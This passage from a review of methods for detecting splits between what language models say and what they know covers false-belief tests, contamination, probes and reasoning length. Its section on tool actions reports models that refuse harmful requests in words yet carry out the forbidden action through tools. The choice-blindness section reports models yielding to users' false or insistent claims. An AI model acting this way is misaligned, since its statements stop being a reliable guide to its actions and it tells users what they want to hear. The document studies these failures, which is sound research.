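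In one story of the second kind, a character named Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The models' reasoning text sometimes included the name of the test. For this story, Claude's reasoning text contained a description of it as a classic false-belief task and the conclusion that Adu would look on the chest, which appears to be the standard answer to a different question. The researchers doubt that pattern-matching explains the failure, since the models did well on other kinds of test. They suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. The study used two stories for each principle and had no human participants, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Some people might also expect Adu to walk to the chest before he looked around.

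Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a much larger sample, giving 41 freely downloadable models 192 short passages (16 versions each of 12 stories). The stories came from a 2023 study, where researchers wrote them from scratch and tested them on people. In 14 of the models (34%), the answers depended reliably on whether the character had been present when someone moved the object. Average accuracy was 56.4%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two places. The best models reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%. Larger models did better, but all 41 were small compared with the leading commercial systems, so the results are weak evidence of what those systems can do.

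The human figure of 82.7% covers only people who had followed the plot. According to Jones and colleagues, 1,156 people took part in the original experiment, and the researchers dropped 513 of them for failing to say where the object was at the start or the end of the story. The models did not have to pass any such check.

The leading systems now often answer short false-belief stories correctly, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes their performance on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) suggests why success and brittleness might go together. The study examined two models of moderate size and found a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that track whether a representation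 no longer matches the current state of the world. The same pattern of activity appeared when the representation was an out-of-date photograph, and in tasks that did not use natural language. This counts against the idea that these models merely repeat memorised stories. It also means a correct answer may not depend on any mechanism specific to beliefs, although the study leaves open whether such mechanisms exist as well.

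### Knowing what a question measures

A model can know what a test is about without remembering its wording. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested these two kinds of knowledge separately in 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, using four psychological questionnaires on personality, values, moral attitudes and "dark" traits.

To test whether models remembered the wording of test items, the researchers gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the text. They scored each answer by how close it was in meaning to the real item, with identical text scoring 1. The models averaged 0.31, no better than the 0.32 scored by a short definition of the trait the item measures, which anyone could write without having seen the item. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 0.56. When the researchers hid the most important word of each item,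 GPT-5 supplied the right one 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%.

The models did far better at matching each item to the trait it measures. Their average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.94, compared with about 0.2 for guessing among five traits. Many could also produce a particular score on request. When Han and colleagues asked for the lowest, middle or highest score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

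Han and colleagues count all of this as contamination, but the F1 score is weak evidence of it. One personality item asks people how "reserved" they think they are. Anyone who understands the word can tell that the item measures extraversion and which answer would produce a low score. A newly written questionnaire might well have given the same result.

For a dissociation experiment, it hardly matters whether a model learned what a questionnaire measures by reading it in training or inferred it from the questions. Suppose a researcher finds that a model reports more honesty on a questionnaire than it shows in a simulated job. The way the model represents itself may differ from how it acts. Or the model may have recognized that the questionnaire was testing honesty and had no such clue in the simulated job. New questions alone would not rule out the second explanation, because the model could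 still infer what they test.

### Finding out what a model has read

Since developers seldom publish their training data, researchers usually have to infer contamination from a model's answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *COGGYM*. CogGym is a collection of 258 published psychology experiments in a common format, so researchers can give the same trials to people and models. For 175 experiments whose materials were text or still images, the team removed identifying details and showed models the instructions, the questions and up to 40 sample trials. The models, which had no internet access, had to name the paper, its authors and the year, describe any formal theory it had tested, and state their confidence.

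Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of the 175 (17%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Models with published weights almost never gave the exact title. Wu and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers matched the human data more closely when the title it gave was closer to the real one. The correlations for these three models were between 0.10 and 0.12, and none was statistically significant.

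This is mildly reassuring, but a model may be able to reproduce an experiment's findings without being able to reproduce the paper's title. The researchers also scored closeness by counting the letter changes needed to turn one title into the other, so a wrong title could score well by chance. And with at most 175 experiments, Gemini's correlation of 0.108 is compatible with a true correlation of either zero or about 0.25.

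Other tests ask the model to pick the original text out of several near copies. A model that has memorised the original should prefer it, but it might also prefer the original because it reads better. In *Seeing Is Locating*, a study of how models rate places around the world, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such tests can be. They wanted to know whether two commercial models had memorised the published descriptions of those places. For each of 200 places, they offered the published description and three near copies, with tiny changes to the coordinates and to the distances of nearby towns, and asked which one appeared word for word in a public dataset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the first option 97% of the time, so they put the original in every position in turn and averaged the results.

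GPT-6 Luna preferred the original published description to its altered copies for 47.2% of the places, where guessing would give 25%. It also scored 47.2% on 200 unpublished descriptions, which the researchers had made by combining the coordinates of one place with the nearby towns of another, and had altered in the same way. The model cannot have memorised these, so something about the altered copies must have distinguished them from the originals. The same difference could explain the whole apparent effect for the published descriptions, without any memorisation. The second model, Jev-1.14, scored 38.5% on the published descriptions and 31.0% on the unpublished ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

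The relevant measure is therefore the difference in scores between published items and comparable items that the model cannot have read. A high score on published items alone may reflect memory, good guessing or a flaw in the test. The comparison works only if the two sets are alike in every other respect, which is easier to arrange for coordinates than for stories about beliefs. Finding no difference rules out only the kind of memory that the test can detect. In a separate test, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher when answer options appeared in their original order, and Wongso and colleagues could not tell whether this came from memory or from the model's preference for options in certain positions.

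### Repairs and their limits

Writing new items prevents a model from reciting a stored item or its answer, but the model may still recognise the type of story, as Claude did with Adu's flower. New items can also soon end up in training data, because researchers publish them and companies may keep the questions users send to their models and later train on them. Hu and colleagues recommend models with published weights, which stay fixed after release. A researcher who has to use a commercial model can at least hold back some items for later use.

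Researchers can also change the surface of an item and keep its structure. New names and objects, or a swap of popcorn and chocolate, leave the reasoning the same, so a model that has only memorised the wording should fail. Swaps can also detect a model that relies on where things are usually found. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually there, and it would fail if the two rooms were swapped. These changes do not detect a model that has learned the typical plot, because they leave the plot intact. To detect such a model, researchers have to change the right answer and keep most of the surface, as Ullman did and as Kosinski's controls do, but this risks adding a new difficulty.

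An experiment on dissociation also needs its two measures to be equally familiar to the model. If the direct question comes from a famous test and the indirect task is new, familiarity alone can produce a gap between the scores. One solution is to use both published and new items for each measure. Suppose a model scores 95% on the direct measure and 60% on the indirect one with published items, but 65% and 60% with new items. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 5, so familiarity with the direct questions is the likely cause of most of it. If the scores on new items were still 95% and 60%, familiarity would explain little. The same design can also reveal a gap that familiarity hides, for example if the model scored 95% on both measures with published items but 90% and 50% with new ones. None of the studies above tested both measures with both kinds of items.

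All of these comparisons assume that the new items are as good as the old ones, which only human participants can show. Jones and colleagues agree that passing a human test does not prove that a model has theory of mind, but they argue that inventing tests nobody has tried on people does not solve the problem. Psychologists have already checked what the old items measure in people. Human data on new items can be expensive to collect, but even a modest number of participants can provide useful data. When Wu and colleagues had 521 people repeat 15 of the CogGym experiments, the new averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noisy data or a faulty conversion of the experiments could not easily explain that gap.

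Human data can also reveal a split that comes from the test materials. In the passages that Trott and colleagues used, the last sentence sometimes stated where a character "thinks" the object is and sometimes where he goes to look for it. Models were more likely to credit the character with a false belief when the sentence contained "thinks". People showed the same difference, and its size was well within the range found among the models. Without the human data, a researcher could easily treat the "thinks" sentences as a direct measure of the model's grasp of the character's belief and the others as an indirect one, and might infer two separate kinds of knowledge about belief.

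## Separate response channels: speech, pointing and their possible equivalents in a model

TJ said that she felt nothing in her left hand, yet she could point with her left thumb to where an experimenter had touched that hand. Pointing revealed information that another spoken question could not, and the experimenters could test it separately from speech. She made no mistakes when the touch and response were on the same hand, which showed that the hand could feel and the thumb could point. An experimenter can test speech in a similar way by putting an object in the right hand and asking what it is. If both channels work when tested separately but still disagree, a faulty channel is an unlikely explanation.

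When a language model answers two written questions, the same calculation produces both answers, one word at a time. The model has no equivalent of a person's ability to point when speech fails. A tendency toward caution that distorts one answer can also distort the other.

Asking both questions in one conversation creates another problem, because the first answer becomes part of the context for the second. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that a model was unreasonably reluctant to abandon its earlier answer when it could see that answer. The bias almost disappeared when they told the model the answer came from a different model. Two matching answers may therefore mean only that the model kept to what it had already written. Separate conversations avoid this, but then two instances answer from two contexts,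 as happened with the medicine and the holiday plan.

Even without a second response channel, adding a cue to the prompt can reveal knowledge that the original prompt misses. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes an experiment on words that six models had failed to produce in twenty attempts. When the researchers supplied the correct opening of the word, the models produced 63% of the words in one group of English items and 49% in another. Repeating the original prompt succeeded only about 11% of the time, and a wrong opening almost never helped. The models evidently had some information about many of the words they could not name. But the correct opening also narrowed the choice, so some successes may have been good guesses.

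### Indirect questions and automatic responses

Many studies of language models call one of their two measures "implicit". In psychology, an implicit attitude arises from automatic processing, which is fast and hard to control. With an indirect question, the researcher does not openly ask for what they want to know, but people can still answer slowly and deliberately.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of whether 83 Dutch speakers associated Straattaal with migrants. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that grew up in multicultural cities and borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families. In an Implicit Association Test, participants sorted words and names with two keys as fast as they could. They did better when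 Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira than with names such as Thomas and Laura. They also rated Straattaal and standard Dutch openly, on a slider from "without migration background" to "with migration background". Both measures linked Straattaal to migrants, but people's scores on the two were only weakly correlated (0.19), and that correlation could be due to chance.

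Models can't press keys, so the researchers gave seven models a word association test instead. Each prompt contained a list of words and two names, and the model had to write one of the names after each word. Most of the models gave Straattaal words mainly to the migrant names, and scores on this test correlated at 0.58 with the models' open ratings. The correlation was higher when the prompt named the categories, though the paper gives it as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another.

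Oldenhof and colleagues then gave the word association test to forty people. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard Dutch word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the two categories and deliberately sorted the words by them. Since people can answer this indirect test deliberately, it can hardly be evidence of an automatic process in a model.

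The gap between 0.19 and 0.58 is less clear. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two measures partly reflect different processes in people, while in models both reflect the same learned associations. This is plausible, but the human correlation is calculated across individuals, while the model correlation is calculated across seven models in three conditions. The models were told to answer as a Straattaal speaker, told to answer as a non-speaker, or given neither instruction. Answering as a speaker weakened the stereotype on both measures, which alone would make the measures correlate.

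*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) uses the labels "explicit" and "implicit" more modestly, as operational names for two ways of asking. It compares what models state about gender with what they write when they generate media content. A gap between the two can matter a great deal to users even if it is not evidence of two kinds of attitude.

### Choice blindness in people and in models

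In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested for it in a task that AI companies use to collect training data, in which people pick the better of two chatbot responses.

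Each of Wu's 50 participants compared 20 pairs of responses. On some trials, the next page showed only one response, and participants were asked why they had preferred it. On four of these trials, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

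A second response channel might show that the share of swaps nobody registered is well below 91%, because Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly objected to it. Some written justifications fitted the participant's original choice, as if the participant remembered it without realising that anything was wrong. Nine participants who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although the questionnaire may have prompted some of them to work it out. Wu also cites recent pupil measurements which suggest that some people detect a swap without reporting it. Many of the choices may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

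In the second experiment, Wu tested fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose one response from each pair and gave its reasons. The user then calmly said the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

Each model's first answer stayed in its context throughout this test. When Wu had the models answer with only a letter, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false attribution rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six still rejected it almost every time.

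Wu concludes that some models only match the user's claim against their own earlier wording, while others reread the original responses, but the results do not settle this. The letter was still in the context, so a missing record cannot explain why DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution. It may have failed to use the letter, or it may have used it and gone along with the user anyway. Models did go along with the user in another condition, where the user recalled the choice correctly but insisted that the other response was much better. Thirteen of the models gave in, at a median rate of 91.4%.

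A more basic difficulty is that a model's memory of the conversation is a transcript. Wu's human participants had to rely on their own memory, which the experimenter could not edit, to notice that the page was false. The models had their true answer in the transcript and could object by comparing it with the false one. Such an objection tells us little about whether a model monitors its own preferences.

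Keeping the first answer out of the transcript does not improve the test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to choose secretly among ten numbered options. Every run produced the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so the model had no particular choice to remember or forget. When the researchers instead put a choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9% when it answered.

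A researcher could also falsify the record. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) uses software to replace every occurrence of one word in a model's unfinished reply with an unrelated word. Judges then assess whether the model comments on the change, gives the right answer anyway or becomes incoherent. This is closer to swapping the photograph, except that replacing the word also destroys the memory that would contradict the change. The model can then detect only that the word does not fit, or that it would have been unlikely to write it.

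### Word probabilities and written answers

If two written answers come through one channel, a researcher might take the second measure from the probabilities that the model computes for possible next words just before it writes. Software can read these probabilities in models that give access to them. To test a model's grammar, for example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", or ask the model which sentence is better.

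The two methods often disagree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that probabilities generally gave better results than questions about language. The answers agreed less with the probabilities the further the question was from next-word prediction. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports a similar gap for judging which of two events is more plausible. With most prompts, most of the models scored at or below chance, although their probabilities showed that they could distinguish plausible from implausible events.

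Models are also poor at reporting the probabilities themselves. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that several models' estimates of word probabilities mostly correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the real values. A later study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), asked models which of two sentences they were more likely to produce and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

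In a loose sense, this is a dissociation between having knowledge and being able to report it, much as many people speak grammatically but would fail a grammar exam. But both methods use the same output. One uses the probability of a sentence, and the other uses (or samples from) the probability of an answer to a question about the sentence. The second task is harder because the model has to understand the question and relate it to the sentence.

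If the researcher instead reads the model's probabilities just before it answers, they hardly provide a second measure, because the software picks the written answer from those same probabilities. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), written ratings correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99 with the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings. Some of the remaining disagreement was technical. Suppose a model gives the rating 30 a probability of 20%, and the ratings 70 and 75 a probability of 12% each. The most probable rating is 30. But if the model writes one digit at a time and the software always picks the most probable digit, the written rating is in the seventies, because 7 (24%) is more probable than 3 (20%) as the first digit.

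A model's output probabilities are a more sensitive measure of the same response channel as its written answers. They contain detail that a single answer hides, such as whether the model wrote "avoid" with a probability of 55% or 99%. They can also be used to score a sentence that the model would almost never write, and *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) argues for this reason that access to them is qualitatively different from access to generated text alone.

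Reading probabilities directly does not remove the effects of wording either. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used nothing but word probabilities to test 17 models on the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues had used. In these, the character either sees someone move an object or misses it, and the last sentence contains "thinks" or "goes to get". One model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, had these scores at the end of its initial training:

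| Verb in the last sentence | Correct when the character missed the move | Correct when the character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | 94% | 19% |
| "goes to get" | 54% | 90% |

Replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" raises the model's score on stories where the character missed the object being moved and lowers it on stories where he saw the move. This is a crossed double dissociation, the pattern that needs the weakest assumptions, and it appears within a single channel. A stronger preference for the object's original location can explain it without supposing that the model has two stores of knowledge. With "thinks", the model chose that location 94% of the time instead of 54% when the character missed the move, and 81% instead of 10% when he saw it. The original location is correct only in the first case. The argument from a crossed pattern assumes that more of the underlying quantity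 never lowers either score, but a stronger preference for the original location lowers the score on stories where the character saw the move.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the internal activity of a smaller OLMo 2 model. They measured how its activity differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed a story they had left out of the measurement. Like the word "thinks", adding the difference to "goes to get" stories improved accuracy when the character had missed the move and reduced accuracy when he had seen it. This is good evidence that the verb caused much of the pattern, but it leaves open whether the model also reasons about beliefs.

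### Tool actions and statements

Many models can now act as well as talk, for example by searching a database, sending an email or making a booking. An assistant might advise a user not to drink alcohol with her medicine and then book a wine tasting for her. This looks much more like a person saying one answer while pointing to another.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) measures such cases by counting how often a model refuses a request in words but carries out the forbidden action anyway. In one of its examples, a model refuses to describe how to access patient records but may retrieve them when it has a tool for doing so. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but once it had tools, its behaviour diverged from its refusal on 52% of the requests it had refused. Command-R-7B refused at a similar rate in chat but diverged about a fifth as often. The gap therefore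 varies greatly between models and is not an inevitable result of adding tools.

For anyone deploying these systems, a model's actions matter more than its statements. But a tool call is weaker evidence of divided knowledge than it seems, because the model has no separate channel for acting. It writes a command by the same process that it uses to write a refusal. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that a program called a harness surrounds the model, processes its output and calls the external tools.

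The measure can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. Adding tools changes the context by introducing descriptions of what the model can do and often instructions to complete a task. The model may also have learned to refuse mainly in conversations, so that its refusals do not carry over to commands. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that instructions stressing safety reduced the divergence for every model, though Qwen's was still 39%. A refusal and a forbidden command are more informative when they occur in the same run, and so in nearly the same context, than when they occur in separate conversations. If a model calls every available tool whatever the request, its command is not evidence of what it knows about a particular request.

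### Probes and answers

A probe seems to offer the most independence, because it reads the model's internal activity and doesn't need an answer. Researchers have often found probes to be more accurate than the model's answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on language models' internal activity, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did.

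The probe also learns from its labelled examples, so its accuracy does not by itself show that the model knew the figures and did not write them down. Suppose the activity contains information about how wealthy and how urban a region is, and the examples teach the probe how these relate to unemployment. The probe could then estimate a region's unemployment rate even if the model had never combined the two into an estimate of its own. Liu, Casper and colleagues reached a related conclusion about true and false statements in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). They found that the advantage of probes over answers often came from better-calibrated confidence on uncertain cases rather than from a larger number of confident correct answers.

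A probe may also be detecting how difficult the question is. If models usually get questions about obscure people wrong, a probe that detects obscurity will predict many of their errors, but those errors could also be predicted from the questions alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions from such features of the prompt. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points more accurately overall, and 2.5 points less accurately for the obscure questions. The paper gives a good reason to expect little more than this. A model's internal activity must contain something that produces a refusal, because the model itself decides to refuse, but it need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

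A model's internal activity sometimes contains information that its output does not. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured error detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding internal activity to everything available from the output improved the score on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task where the output already allowed almost perfect detection, the gains were below 0.005. For our purposes, these gains are more informative than a probe's total accuracy because they exclude what the output already contained.

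In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on a model's own activity as it processed a question and another on a different model's activity, and had both predict whether the first model would answer correctly. If the two classifiers do equally well, the prediction needs no private information from the first model, and they may be detecting something about the question that any model would represent.

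Finally, a probe can find a stable pattern that represents something other than truth. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of finding a pattern for correctness. The first compared a model's activity after a correct answer with its activity after no answer. The resulting pattern was highly consistent across questions, but when they used it to choose answers to science questions, Gemma-2-2B scored only 27.6%, compared with 44.4% using its word probabilities. The pattern seems to have reflected the presence of an answer rather than its correctness. The second method compared correct answers with wrong ones and raised the score to 66.5%. This higher score may not be evidence of hidden knowledge, since the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

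Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's internal activity mainly reflected whether it was recalling knowledge. False answers built from learned associations therefore produced activity much like that of true answers, and a probe that detects recall would miss them.

Probes can still be useful, but they are not independent in the way that TJ's thumb was, because the model computes its answer from the same activity that the probe reads. If a misunderstanding of the question has already shaped that activity, the answer and the probe's reading will both be wrong.

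### Forcing a known split

A researcher can test whether a probe merely tracks a language model's answers by deliberately making some of those answers false. This is easy to do by instructing the model to answer "yes" to every question, whatever the truth. The researcher then checks whether the probe follows the new answers or still matches the original ones. This is called a positive control, in which experimenters create the effect they are looking for and check that their instrument detects it.

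Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used this control to study whether models believe they are sentient. They asked models questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" and negated versions of them. The models usually denied being sentient. Kaiser and Enderby also trained three kinds of probe on questions with known answers, to estimate whether the model took "yes" to be the true answer, regardless of what it was about to write.

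With Qwen3-32b, two of the probes gave results that could have been mistaken for a hidden belief. The model confidently agreed with statements that it was *not* sentient, but on average these probes gave "yes" a probability below 50%. The forced answers cast doubt on that result. When instructed to say "yes", the model did so almost every time. One of the two, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between average activity for "yes" and "no" questions. It rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 on claims that the model was sentient, so it largely followed the output. The third probe, a logistic regression, moved somewhat but stayed below 0.25. It was also the most accurate on held-out questions with known answers, and it agreed with the model's denials throughout.

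Without the control, a researcher who had used only the mass-mean probe might have reported a split between what the model states and what it believes. The logistic probe passed the control, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. All three probes were trained on examples with forced "yes" and "no" instructions, so the logistic probe had learned to discount this kind of false answer. Training alone did not guarantee success, since the other two probes failed after training on the same examples. The logistic probe may also have been tracking the answer the model would have given without the instruction. A probe for that usual answer would stay just as steady if the model had learned to deny sentience whatever else its activity contained.

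To separate belief from the usual answer, a researcher needs questions where the usual answer is false. Kaiser and Enderby looked for these among topics where training may push a model to deny knowledge it has. They asked about fraud and cybersecurity, including whether the model knew how people construct prompts to get round content filters. Qwen3-32b often denied having such knowledge, while the logistic probe put the probability of "yes" close to one. The same happened on questions where the model had attributed the knowledge to language models in general but denied having it itself, which makes the denial especially hard to believe.

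This is better evidence that the probe can depart from the model's usual answer. But the probe may simply have learned to answer "yes" to any question of the form "do you have knowledge about" something forbidden. Its training data included a hundred questions about drugs, weapons and violent crime, all with the assumed answer that the model had the knowledge. Testing the probe on similar questions about invented crimes or non-existent drugs, where the true answer is "no", would help to rule this out. So would training a probe without any questions about denied knowledge and then testing it on them.

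## Stand-ins for reaction time

When a person answers by pressing a key, the experimenter can record both which key they pressed and how long they took. The Implicit Association Test, which Oldenhof and colleagues used to study attitudes to Straattaal, depends on response time because it can reveal a conflict that the answers alone would hide. A participant can sort every item correctly under both pairings but take longer under one, which suggests that a learned association was pulling her towards the other key.

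Because both measurements come from the same trial, the experimenter does not have to ask a second question with its own wording and difficulty. Participants also have little control over a delay of a fraction of a second, although they can influence it somewhat. *Detecting Compromised Implicit Association Test Results Using Supervised Learning* (2019) describes software for catching distorted results. Lapses of attention and careless key presses also affect the times, so researchers usually discard extreme times. Oldenhof and colleagues dropped any trial faster than 400 milliseconds or slower than ten seconds.

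A language model's response time is not a useful equivalent of human reaction time. The model passes the context through the same fixed series of layers for every word it writes, however easy or hard the choice, so a one-word reply takes about as long when its probability was 55% as when it was 99%. The time depends mainly on the hardware, the size of the model and the length of its output. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, one home video took about 15 seconds to process with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and allowing reasoning text made processing three to four times slower.

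Researchers have therefore tried to measure the model's processing in other ways. They have mostly judged these measures by whether the values are higher for questions that people take longer to answer.

### The gap between the top two answers

The simplest substitute for reaction time uses the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, took the logarithm of each answer's probability, corrected it for that answer's baseline probability, and subtracted the second-highest value from the highest. Without the correction, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a gap of 2.2, and probabilities of 55% and 45% give a gap of 0.2.

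The researchers gave people and models three kinds of logic problem. In the first, participants completed inferences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". In the second, they judged whether an argument was valid. On both, the models' gaps were smaller for problems that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem and whether the model was right. The third was the Wason selection task, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. On this task, the gap had no reliable relation to human response times.

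Like other measures based on output probabilities, the gap is not a second response channel. A small gap is also ambiguous, because it can occur with or without a conflict in the model. A model with no information about a medicine might give "safe" and "unsafe" 50% each. A model might also do this if strong evidence of danger conflicts with an equally strong tendency to reassure the user.

### Change across the layers

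The gap describes only the end of the calculation. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, studied the earlier stages in 18 language models and two image classifiers. The last step of a language model turns the activity of its final layer into word probabilities. The researchers also applied that step to every earlier layer, to estimate roughly what the model would have answered had it stopped there.

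The items covered six domains: recalling capital cities, recognising them, classifying animals, resisting gender stereotypes, judging arguments and recognising distorted images. Many had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is tempting because it is far larger.

At each layer, let *d* be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. If *d* never falls below zero, the "change of mind" score is zero. Otherwise the score is min(0, *d* at the final layer) − *m*, where *m* is the lowest value that *d* reaches. If *d* drops to −2 in the middle layers and finishes at 1.5, the score is 2. A second measure, "time to decision", is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead through the final layer.

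Both measures were generally higher on items with a tempting answer. On the questions about capitals, OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the larger city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the larger city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout.

Hu and colleagues then used such measures to predict human accuracy, response times, use of the backspace key and mouse movements. For example, someone who clicks "mammal" for a whale may first move the mouse towards "fish". They started with a prediction from the final probabilities alone and added one layer measure at a time. Many additions improved the prediction, although many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost nothing. The layers evidently contain some information about human difficulty that the final probabilities lack.

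It is less clear whether these measures show conflict. The question of Illinois's capital has a tempting wrong answer, Chicago, because the capital is not the state's largest city. But such capitals also tend to be less famous, so the model may settle on them late simply because they appeared less often in its training data. The gender items avoid this problem because each profession appeared in two nearly identical versions, such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother" and "The carpenter is somebody's grandfather". Change of mind, the measure designed to capture a reversal, did not show the expected increase on these items, which were the best matched, or on the logical arguments, though time to decision did better.

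Two answers could conflict without a reversal if both stayed equally strong throughout. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for this case. It gives each belief a dominance score between 0 and 1, averaged over the layers, and defines conflict as *a* × *b* × (1 − |*a* − *b*|), where *a* and *b* are the dominance scores of the two beliefs. Two beliefs at 0.8 have a conflict score of 0.64, while beliefs at 0.8 and 0.2 have a score of 0.06. This measure is closer to what a dissociation experiment needs, provided that the dominance scores measure beliefs and not just which words are active.

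### The length of reasoning text

The best-known substitute is the length of a model's reasoning text, which researchers count in tokens (words and word fragments). *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared this length with human response times on seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

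The length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within each kind of problem. The correlation between kinds of problem was 0.97, but that figure uses only one average for each kind. The correlation within kinds is more relevant here, and it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

The result has held up on other material. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) tested six models on dilemmas about which social media posts to remove. Where a model wrote twice as much, people took between 6% and 21% longer, depending on the model. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people choose the better of two explanations for short stories. Because longer items take longer to read, he controlled for length. The correlations for seven reasoning models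 still ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model told to think step by step, reached 0.20. The difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 could have been due to chance.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises a dispute over what the correlation means. Ivan Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write long texts even for "2 + 2", and Marin Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose behaviour can correlate without any shared mechanism. De Varda's team replied that they were describing a regularity that needs explaining, and were not claiming that people and models use the same algorithms.

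Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on the model's effort setting. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, and the average match was almost identical at all three settings. They conclude that models learn in training how to distribute their effort. But the setting hardly changed the length of the text, especially for arithmetic, so there was little reason for the match to change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect as if it had one. A better test would use a model whose amount of reasoning changes substantially with the setting. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium.

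The study's arithmetic results are more informative. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. A general tendency to be wordy would not easily explain this difference.

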